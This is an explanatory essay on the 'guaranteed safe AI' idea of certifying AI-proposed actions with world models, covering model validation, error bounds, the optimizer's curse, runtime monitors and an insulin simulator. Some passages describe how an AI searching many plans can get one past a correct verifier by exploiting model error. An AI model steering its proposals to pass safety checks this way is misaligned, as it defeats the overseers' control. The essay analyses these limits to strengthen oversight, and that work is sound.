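# Can models of biology, power grids and computer networks certify AI-proposed actions?

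## What it means to certify an action with a model

Some AI safety researchers propose letting an AI system act only when a mathematical model of the world shows that the risk of harm stays below a stated limit. For example, an AI system that helps run a regional power grid might ask to open a circuit breaker and take one transmission line out of service for an hour, because this would spread power more evenly over the remaining lines. The operator cannot try this out first. If it is a mistake, other lines may overload and disconnect, and customers may lose power within minutes.

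To approve such a request based on a model, a regulator would need a written definition of the harm (say, any customer losing supply in the next hour) and a limit on its probability (say, one in a million). The regulator would also need a model that takes the present state of the grid and the proposed switching and returns the possible outcomes, and a calculation using that model that puts the probability of harm below the limit. Finally, there would have to be a reason to believe the model is accurate for this grid, at that time, and for this kind of action. Writing the definition and doing the calculation are mostly mathematics and computing. Deciding whether to believe the model requires evidence, and biology, power engineering and network security have long records to draw on.

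### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this arrangement a general form, and a UK funding programme called Safeguarded AI later built on it. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it. The AI system can be of any kind, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

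The paper's appendix formally defines a world model *m* as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model *m*. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For the grid, ψ(π, *m*) might be the probability, according to *m*, that every customer keeps supply, and the permitted range might be everything above 0.999999. The function returns a set of distributions rather than just one because modellers sometimes cannot say how likely a person is to do one thing or another. They can instead list the possibilities and require the specification to hold for each.

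ψ(π, *m*) does not refer to the real world, so a proof that the probability of harm is zero shows only that it is zero in the model. A separate condition in the definition links the model to reality: the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and overestimate them where feasible. The verifier works only on the model, so it cannot check this condition.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept this dependence because they think testing alone is worse. A car that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them, the record no longer applies. Also, without a world model, one can prove things only about a system's outputs, but regulators care about outcomes.

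The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no explicit model. Assumptions about the world sit in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
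- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps made with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

One system can use models at different levels, such as strong models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. According to the paper, models that engineers write by hand can be expected to reach Level 4 or 5, and the same passage mentions epidemic simulators. That seems too high for an epidemic simulator or a grid model, which is closest to Level 3, and only if someone has audited all of it.

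The word "causal" in Levels 2 and 3 matters because a switching operation is an intervention, an action taken to change a system. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that a model may learn from data that collisions are more common in poor visibility, yet not show how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. Similarly, if grid operators take lines out of service mainly when load is light, their records will show few failures while lines are out. A model that learned this pattern would make the AI system's request look safe even on a day of heavy load, when it is most dangerous.

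Dalrymple and colleagues also don't expect a model to stay accurate forever. They recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model has become inaccurate, and keeping a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. An approval can also expire after a fixed time, which shortens the period over which the model must be accurate. They add that the calculation can account for uncertainty about the model, which weakens the guarantee accordingly, though people dispute whether enough of the guarantee remains.

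### Verification, validation and a falling ball

Engineers who rely on simulations have terms for these doubts. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) explains them with a simple example. Someone wants to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower to drop it from is 60 metres high. The model assumes a constant acceleration *g*, so a fall from height *h* takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds. The example supposes we know only that *g* lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared.

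Verification asks whether the computer program solves the model's equations correctly. For the ball this is easy, since anyone can compare the program's output with the formula. Most serious models have no such formula, so engineers test the program on problems with known answers. Passing many tests does not prove a large program free of error. Even so, Babuška and Oden argued in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that modellers can verify programs with high confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

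Validation compares the model with the real system, for a stated use. The experimenters time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a typical error of a tenth of a second, and use the times to narrow the range of *g*. Adjusting a model's inputs to fit observations in this way is called calibration. They then predict the time for a 60-metre drop, and the measured time agrees well with the prediction.

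Uncertainty quantification calculates how uncertain a model's answer is when all the sources of uncertainty are combined. Before any measurement, the range of *g* alone means that a fall from 100 metres could take anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. This is parametric uncertainty, or uncertainty about the values of a model's inputs. More drops with a better stopwatch will shrink it.

A model calibrated on the bowling ball gets a basketball wrong, because it leaves out air resistance and no single value of *g* suits both balls. This is structural error, which remains even when every input is right. One correction the National Research Council describes grows with the height of the drop and depends on the ball's radius and density. The corrected model fits the drops that people have timed. But a real ball in a long fall eventually reaches a constant speed, and the model's ball never does, so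 the predictions become wrong at some greater height. The committee leaves open what that height is. A proper equation for drag does better, but it is still hard to say how accurate it is for a softball, which nobody has dropped. The softball's size and density are within the range of the tested balls, but its surface is different. The committee called it "an open question" how much wider the prediction's uncertainty range should be as a result.

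The committee calls this kind of inadequacy the hardest part of the process and arguably the most important, since careful accounting for every other uncertainty may mean nothing if the model is grossly wrong. Calibration can also hide the inadequacy, because the fitting procedure adjusts the inputs to compensate for wrong equations. The fitted value of *g* then offsets the model's errors and is no longer a measurement of gravity.

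Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about conditions that the model takes as given. Suppose the drop will take place outdoors next month. Even a model that is perfect for every wind speed may leave the answer uncertain, because it doesn't predict the wind. On the grid, parametric uncertainty might concern the electrical properties of a line, structural error might come from simplifying the behaviour of a solar plant's control software, and scenario uncertainty might concern a storm that arrives at half past four.

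### Chance and ignorance

A probability can describe chance in the system, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, or ignorance about the system, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with two stockpiles of weapons. In the first, manufacturing faults give each weapon an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. In the second, the design relies on speculative science that nobody can test, and experts see a 10 per cent chance that the science is wrong, in which case none of the weapons work. A single weapon from either stockpile has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that two weapons both fail is 1 per cent in the first stockpile and 10 per cent in the second.

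A limit on the risk of each action doesn't distinguish between risk from chance events and risk from errors in the model, but the difference matters for an AI system that makes many requests. Suppose a verifier approves 1,000 switching actions a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand probability of causing a blackout. If that probability comes from chance events, such as lightning striking at the wrong moment, there will be about one blackout a year on average. If it comes from a one-in-a-thousand probability that the model's physics is wrong, there will almost certainly be no blackouts, but in the unlikely case that the physics is wrong, every action could cause one. In practice, somebody would intervene after the first few blackouts, which is a good argument for monitors.

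Very small probabilities are hard to estimate with a model. The usual method is to run the model many times with random inputs and count the bad outcomes, but very rare outcomes hardly ever turn up. When they do, the model is often working under extreme conditions, where its ability to reproduce reality is most doubtful. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for overestimation, but assuming the worst throughout may leave a range too wide to decide anything. The National Research Council considers a system that fails if any of its 15 components fails, where each component's failure probability lies between 0.002 and 0.007. Worst-case reasoning shows only that the system's failure probability lies between 0.03 and 0.10. Assuming that the components' probabilities vary independently narrows this range a good deal, but somebody then has to justify that assumption.

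### Validated for what?

So nobody can validate a model once and for all. The National Research Council found that simply declaring a model "validated" cannot be justified. A proper statement specifies which quantity the model predicts, how accurately, and under what conditions. The ball model is accurate for bowling balls up to 60 metres but inaccurate for basketballs, so its average accuracy across the two would not be useful.

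The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned this into a nine-step procedure, which it recommends to medical device manufacturers who submit simulation results. Pathmanathan (2024) describes the steps in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The manufacturer first states a specific question about the real world, such as whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering the question, including what other evidence will be used alongside it. Next, the manufacturer assesses how likely the model is to contribute to a wrong decision and how badly that could harm a patient, and matches the amount of evidence to that risk. The guidance sets no fixed pass mark, and it covers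 only models based on physical or biological mechanisms, not purely statistical or machine-learning models. The FDA's separate draft guidance on AI models used in decisions about drugs begins with the same steps.

How much evidence a model needs for a given context of use depends heavily on whether the situation repeats, as it does daily in weather forecasting. The National Research Council compared a year of forecasts of the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma, with what happened. Ninety per cent of the actual highs were within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast. For the simple rule that tomorrow will be like today, the equivalent range was 14°F. A user can trust those ranges without understanding the forecasting model because there were hundreds of chances to check them.

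Most requests from an AI system would be harder to certify than one about a ball, which has only a handful of relevant properties. A power grid or a human body has thousands, and the National Research Council notes that with so many dimensions, virtually any new case lies outside the region that past observations enclose. If an AI system is useful because it finds actions nobody had thought of, those actions will fall outside that region especially often.

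### Why nobody can prove such a model true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, went further and argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which requires much more than checking its code. They had in mind the groundwater and rock models that governments wanted to use to show that a nuclear waste site was safe.

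The paper argues that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing from outside can interfere. A model of groundwater is open because its inputs are not fully known, it averages away detail below a certain scale, and even its data rest on assumptions about the instruments. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came out right is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must be raining because a friend who stays home on wet days is at home. More than one model can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other unnoticed. Successful predictions can therefore confirm a model only partially. The paper adds that the same no doubt holds for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

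The logic is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to, because it applies to every claim about the physical world, including the claim that a bridge will stand. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving a theory of steel true. The National Research Council warns that refusing to use any model until someone has proved it accurate can mean failing to act when action is needed. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists divided between those who thought validation essential and those who thought it impossible, but much of that disagreement disappears once "valid" means "accurate enough for this purpose".

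The evidence that Oreskes and colleagues put in a footnote is harder to rebut. It comes from post-audits, in which researchers check a model's forecast years later against what happened. A review of five post-audits found that none of the models had accurately predicted the future, although models of this kind often match past data well. Some of the modellers had calibrated on short records that missed the range of natural conditions. Five studies from one field, all more than thirty years old, cannot establish how well models predict in general, but they do show that a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will predict accurately when conditions change.

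Engineers often call chance irreducible and ignorance reducible, since further study can remove ignorance. That distinction is not much help when a decision has a deadline. For certification, irreducible model error is error that the available data and computing cannot remove before the decision has to be made. A guarantee can allow for chance that people have measured well. For example, a factory with long records of its failure rate can state a limit and keep to it. But ignorance can be irreducible in practice. A taller tower would settle how the ball falls from 100 metres, but not for someone who needs the answer today. Oreskes and colleagues observe that to know the properties of an underground rock formation perfectly, one would have to mine out the region being modelled. The grid operator, with an hour to decide on a request, is in much the same position about any network behaviour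 that no recorded disturbance has revealed.

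## How model error limits a bound on risk

Because a verifier's calculation holds only within the model, a regulator also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Call a model valid for an action if the true probability of harm is no higher than the calculated one. The laws of probability then give

P(harm) = P(harm | valid) × P(valid) + P(harm | invalid) × P(invalid),

where the vertical bar means "given that the model is". Neither P(valid) nor P(harm | invalid) can exceed 1, so

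P(harm) ≤ P(harm | valid) + P(invalid).

Suppose a verifier proves that a switching action has at most a one-in-a-million probability of causing a blackout if the model is valid, and the engineers who built the model think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is invalid. Adding the two gives a bound on the total risk of 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. Proving a bound of one in a billion instead would lower the total only to 0.001000001, so reducing it substantially requires a model that is less likely to be invalid.

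The inequality is pessimistic because it treats every invalid model as certain to cause harm. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the full equation. In its example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A grid operator could also set P(harm | invalid) below one, since most switching actions are harmless whether or not the model is right. But because this probability describes what happens when the model is wrong, the operator has to estimate it from evidence other than the model, such as a long record of similar actions.

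Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is extremely small, a flaw more likely means that the true risk is higher, because practically any other value is above the stated one.

One statistical analysis of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Retraction rates are only a rough guide to engineering models, but they suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is an optimistic estimate for a complicated model. Some flaws are in the calculation. A widely used search routine in the Java programming language contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because it appeared only with very large lists. Formal proof is good at removing errors of this kind, but a proof that starts from a model can't remove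 flaws in the model or in the theory behind it.

A second model can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being invalid, the chance that both are invalid is then one in a million. But two grid simulators may use the same database of generator settings, and a wrong entry would then make both wrong.

### Errors over many steps

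Dalrymple and colleagues work through a version of this problem in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. If a verifier proves that a policy meets the specification in the model, the policy will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99 per cent over 10 steps, 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000 steps. If each step lasts a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours. Keeping the bound at 99.9 per cent for that long would require an ε of about one in a million.

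The formula requires ε to hold at every step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and it gives only a minimum. One wrong equation can make a model wrong at every step, as with the 1,000 switching actions that all relied on the same physics. If that is the only way the model can be wrong, the one-in-a-thousand chance of error applies once rather than at each step, and the guarantee stays at 99.9 per cent however many steps there are.

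Approvals that expire quickly don't solve the problem unless someone checks the model against new measurements between approvals. A hundred approvals of 10 steps each cover 1,000 steps, and without those checks the guarantee over all of them is still 37 per cent.

### How much testing a small number needs

Testing is the most direct way to justify a figure like one in a thousand. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value that gives that result a probability of 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

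It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model fails less than once in a thousand trials. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about three million trials. At one trial a day, 3,000 trials would take about eight years and three million would take more than 8,000. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

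The same rule applies to a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without intervention. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is three per million miles, and a car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37 per cent chance of doing the same.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent, which is where epidemics and blackouts cause trouble. An epidemic produces case counts for thousands of districts every week, but infections cross district borders, and a new variant can make the forecasts wrong everywhere at once. If the errors in *n* districts all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent districts. With 1,000 districts and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10. For a question about pandemics in general, each pandemic is closer to a single trial. There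 have been about five respiratory pandemics since 1918, and even a model that had been right about all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

Large blackouts are also rare, and engineers change the equipment and the rules after each one, so the next blackout happens on a different grid. Data from ordinary days are plentiful, but they mostly test a model in mild conditions, so they are weak evidence about how it will perform when two power stations have failed and demand is at its peak. Recording one disturbance with a hundred instruments does not provide a hundred independent tests of the model.

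### The discrepancy term

Another approach is to estimate the model's structural error and include it in the prediction. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), introduced the standard way of doing this. They write each observation as

*z* = η(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + *e*.

Here η is the computer model, *x* describes the conditions, θ stands for the unknown parameters and *e* is measurement error. The discrepancy δ(*x*) is the difference between reality and the model's output when the parameters have their true values. Nobody knows its shape, so the method starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and uses the data to estimate δ and θ together.

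Many combinations of θ and δ fit the same data. The lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) use a "simple machine" whose output, according to the model, is β times its input *x*. Suppose the measured output is always about 0.6*x*. The model may be perfect, with β equal to 0.6, or β may be 0.65 and friction, which the model leaves out, may reduce the output by 0.05*x*. The observations depend only on the sum of the two terms, so more measurements of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations. Either one correctly predicts the output of the machine as it stands. But if someone oils the machine and removes the friction, the first explanation predicts 0.6*x* and the second 0.65*x*.

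Certification needs predictions about interventions, such as oiling the machine. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) also report that the method can give unreasonable parameter values but predicts the physical response more reliably. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the initial assumptions about the discrepancy can affect the parameter estimates however much data people collect.

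Sometimes the harm depends on a quantity nobody has measured, such as the voltage at a substation with no recorder during a disturbance that has never happened. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that a discrepancy term fitted to the observed outputs doesn't describe the error in an unobserved output. A modeller could add a second discrepancy term for that error, but couldn't test that term.

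One partial remedy is to fit several outputs, or several operating conditions, at once, as *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends. With the simple machine, a few measurements after oiling would settle the question. On a power grid, the equivalent of oiling the machine is a deliberate test on the live system, and operators have good reason to avoid the severe tests that would be most informative. Modellers can also restrict δ using known physics, for instance that friction never adds energy.

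### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that estimates a range for the next outcome using a model's forecast and only the sizes of its past errors. Suppose a model has made 99 forecasts of the load on a transmission line, all for cases that weren't used to fit it. The method sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 5 megawatts. The prediction interval for the next load is the forecast plus or minus 5 megawatts. If the next case is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it is among the 90 smallest and the actual load falls within the interval.

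This method works for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets a wide interval. It requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. It also guarantees coverage only on average. If one day in 20 falls in a heatwave, an interval could contain the outcome on 94 per cent of other days but only 14 per cent of heatwave days and still have 90 per cent coverage overall. For very small risks, there is again too little data. To give a finite interval that misses at most once in a million times, the method needs at least 999,999 past cases.

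An intervention can break the exchangeability of past and future errors. Suppose a neighbouring line was in service during all 99 past forecasts, and the AI system now proposes to disconnect it. Power will flow differently, so the past errors can't guarantee a limit on the model's new error, which might be 5 megawatts or 50.

Statisticians can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions, but they then need cases in which operators took the proposed action, and must know how likely operators were to take it. No such cases exist for an action that nobody has tried. Other versions of the method widen the interval after each miss, which keeps the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval close to its target over a long run. That suits a daily temperature forecast, where one miss usually does little harm, but the first miss on a power grid might be a blackout.

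### Picking the best of a hundred actions

An AI system adds a further bias when it proposes the action that looks best among many candidates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose the system compares 100 switching plans, each of which would really save £10,000. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £4,000. The highest of 100 such estimates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the system will tend to propose a plan with an estimated saving of about £20,000 that will really save £10,000.

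*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for shorter lists, where the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It also gives a short proof that choosing the option with the highest unbiased estimate never leads to an underestimate on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

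These figures assume equally good options, which is the worst case. The bias is smaller when some options really are better, though it shrinks more slowly than first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The bias also shrinks if the errors are positively correlated, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option ranks highest.

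The curse also affects estimates of risk. Suppose the limit is a one-in-10,000 probability of a blackout, and the true probability for each of the 100 plans is one in 1,000, so none should pass. The model's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about three in either direction (a standard deviation of half a power of ten). Each plan therefore has a 2.3 per cent chance of looking at least ten times safer than it is, and so passing. If the errors are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 plans passes, and the AI system can submit that one even though the verifier has calculated everything correctly. When an AI system searches for plans, the inequality therefore has to be valid for every action the system might propose, which is much harder to establish than validity for one action chosen in advance.

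Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. With the right prior, this removes the bias. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, a question that is hardest to answer for the novel actions that make an AI system useful.

A second model trained on separate data can still overstate the benefits of the actions it evaluates, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no method could beat random assignment, yet evaluating the chosen assignments with a predictive model produced apparent employment gains of around 60 per cent. They also show mathematically that large false gains can appear even when the model is accurate,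 stable and well calibrated on past data, the past assignments were random, and separate models choose and evaluate the policy. A small bias on past data can become a large one under a new policy, and the optimiser selects the cases where the bias is favourable.

Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in one leading management journal that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and 53 of them relied on this kind of evaluation. The gains may still be real. After seeing the criticism, the designers of one refugee-matching method established that it brings gains, using estimates that need no predictive model. Such estimates work best when past decisions were random, so they are less suited to power grids, where operators don't switch lines at random.

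### Has the difficulty only moved into the model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think problems like these undermine the whole approach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says of the three-part design that "you've just moved [the original problem] around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance Mars lander to make a similar argument. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed but proved nothing about the physical landing.

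Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both. She accepts that any guarantee is about a model, but argues that it can still support substantive claims about safety.

The defenders first reply that the calculation can include uncertainty about the model. Martinez Suñe, in a comment on Dickson's post, points out that the approach doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero. This answers the charge that the defenders promise certainty, but it doesn't make the resulting bound small, because someone still has to estimate P(invalid), and the testing needed to justify a small estimate is often unavailable. Averaging over many candidate models helps if one of them is close to the truth, but if they all leave out the same control software, they may agree closely and all be wrong.

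A model can also allow for a set of possible behaviours without giving each one a probability. Ammann's example is a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This can be true without being exact, so a verifier can safely rely on it. The approach works well where physics or hardware sets a firm limit, as with a pump that cannot deliver more than a certain amount per hour. Where there is no firm limit, the modeller has to choose how wide the set should be. If a line overloads at 100 megawatts and the model allows for loads of 60 to 90, the action passes. If the modeller widens the range to between 40 and 110 to be safe, the verifier has to reject the action, even if an overload is very unlikely. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the reply, called it "risible" to claim that bounds which are both sound and informative are feasible. That goes too far in general, since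 engineers routinely use such bounds for simple devices, but defenders of the claim still have to show that it holds for whole grids or populations.

Ammann's biological example shows how hard it is to choose the set. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair lets the virus in. She notes that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The check may still not be cautious enough, because HIV normally needs two different proteins on the cell surface to enter, and testing strictly one pair at a time could miss it.

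Runtime monitors are more promising. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. It has to prove only that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in a state from which the simpler controller can recover. The inequality then becomes

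P(harm) ≤ P(harm | valid) + P(invalid) × P(monitor or backup fails | invalid).

If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being invalid, and the monitor and backup together prevent harm in 99 per cent of those cases, the earlier proven bound of one in a million rises to about one in 90,000. Without the monitor and backup, it would be roughly 90 times higher. A guarantee that depends on assumptions gives people a good reason to monitor those assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but isn't quite fair in saying it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

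The 99 per cent figure also needs evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting it takes about 300 cases in which the model was wrong, with the monitor and backup preventing harm in every one. Engineers can create such cases deliberately, but only for the kinds of error they have thought of. The warning also has to arrive while recovery is still possible. Protective equipment on a grid can act within a fraction of a second, but an epidemic model's error may take weeks to show up in the case counts, and nobody can take back an injected dose of insulin.

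Defenders point out that every safety method assumes something about the world, and that a world model makes its assumptions explicit so that other people can challenge them. This is an advantage over relying on an AI system's training, but some methods assume much less than others. A device that limits how much power a plant can export depends on far fewer facts than a model of the whole grid does. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an AI system can correct its plan as it goes and needs only one route to a harmful outcome, while a certificate has to cover every route.

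Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that are well understood scientifically and don't behave chaotically. She thinks it doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their differences average out in a large group. These limits make her claim easier to test. She names electrical grids as a good fit, but whether they are depends on how closely grid models have matched real disturbances.

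## The insulin simulator that regulators accepted in place of animal tests

Blood sugar ought to be a good subject for a world model, because physiologists have spent decades measuring how the body handles glucose, and a wrong dose of insulin usually shows its effect within hours. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues, so they have to take it for life. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over the years, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death the same day.

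An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator to test such algorithms before anyone tried them on a patient.

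### How the simulator works

The simulator divides the body into compartments, like tanks joined by pipes, and tracks how much glucose and insulin each one holds. Glucose has two compartments, one for the blood and one for slower tissues such as muscle. In the blood, the amount of glucose changes at a rate equal to

liver production + absorption from food − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into the tissues.

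A meal passes through two stomach compartments, one solid and one liquid, and then the gut. Insulin from the pump passes through two compartments under the skin before it reaches the blood and liver, and this delay is much of what makes dosing hard. Once there, insulin reduces the liver's production of glucose and increases its use by the tissues. In the 2008 version, the tissues use glucose at the rate

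(V₀ + V₁X) × G / (K + G),

where G is the glucose in the tissues, X is the delayed action of insulin, and V₀, V₁ and K are constants that differ from person to person.

The whole model has 26 such constants, and a virtual patient is one set of values for them. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a population of 300 virtual patients, made up of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The virtual adults need between 21 and 98 units of insulin a day.

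The algorithm under test receives readings from a simulated sensor instead of the true glucose level. The sensor adds a time lag, a calibration error and random noise in which each error resembles the one before. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors exceeded 20 mg/dl in 8.7 per cent of the real readings and 8.6 per cent of the simulated ones. But the comparison covered only the sizes of the errors, not their timing, and an algorithm can cope with scattered errors more easily than with an hour of readings that are all too high.

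The simulated pump delivers insulin in discrete steps and can reproduce failures that nobody would test on a person. In one test, the pump jammed at its maximum rate and began to empty its 300-unit reservoir. A virtual patient who was unusually sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes, while an insensitive one took more than two hours to fall as far. Designers can use figures like these to determine how quickly an alarm has to work.

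### Why the patients came from people without diabetes

The developers could not choose realistic constants from measurements of blood glucose and insulin alone, because many combinations of constants fit the same measurements. For example, faster absorption of glucose from a meal can offset faster use by the tissues. Researchers can estimate absorption, liver production and tissue use separately by putting one chemical tracer in the meal and infusing two others into a vein.

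When the developers designed the simulator, such measurements existed for only one large group, 204 people without diabetes, according to a 2016 doctoral thesis by Visentin. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains how the developers adapted these data. They kept the covariance matrix, which describes how much the constants vary between people and which ones vary together. They changed only some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production. They also raised average insulin sensitivity for children and lowered it for adolescents.

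This was a reasonable use of the best data available, but it assumed that people with diabetes vary in the same way as people without it. An error in that assumption would matter more for safety than for average performance. If real patients vary more than the virtual ones, the simulator contains too few of the very sensitive people whom an ordinary dose can harm.

### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of control algorithms for the artificial pancreas. In April it allowed a human trial of one algorithm to begin based on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues described this as a precedent, but they thought it premature to speak of an FDA approval label and wrote that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, repeated that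 simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials and not a substitute for them.

So the simulator only had to be as good a guide as an animal trial. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 virtual patients would represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals. A simulated day also takes less than two seconds, so developers can try many more meals and faults. If the simulator was wrong, the error would probably show up in the next step, a short trial in a hospital with staff watching. A certificate that let an algorithm skip that trial would have needed much stronger evidence.

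Heart models have also compared well with animal tests. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used 1,213 virtual heart cells to predict which of 62 compounds can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The simulation was 89 per cent accurate, against 75 per cent for experiments on rabbit hearts. That is a good reason to stop the rabbit experiments, but an 11 per cent error rate is far too high to certify a drug.

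### Low blood sugar and the 2013 repair

The 2008 version turned out to describe low blood sugar poorly, even though the developers had checked it against several kinds of clinical data, including glucose readings from adults whose blood sugar doctors had deliberately and moderately lowered.

Dalla Man and colleagues traced the problem to the equation for glucose use by the tissues. In that equation, a given amount of insulin has the same action X whether blood sugar is 150 or 55 mg/dl. But insulin-infusion experiments in people with type 1 diabetes had shown that insulin's action grows when blood sugar falls below a certain level. This is a structural error, and refitting V₁ could not have removed it, because a value large enough for low blood sugar would be too large for the normal range.

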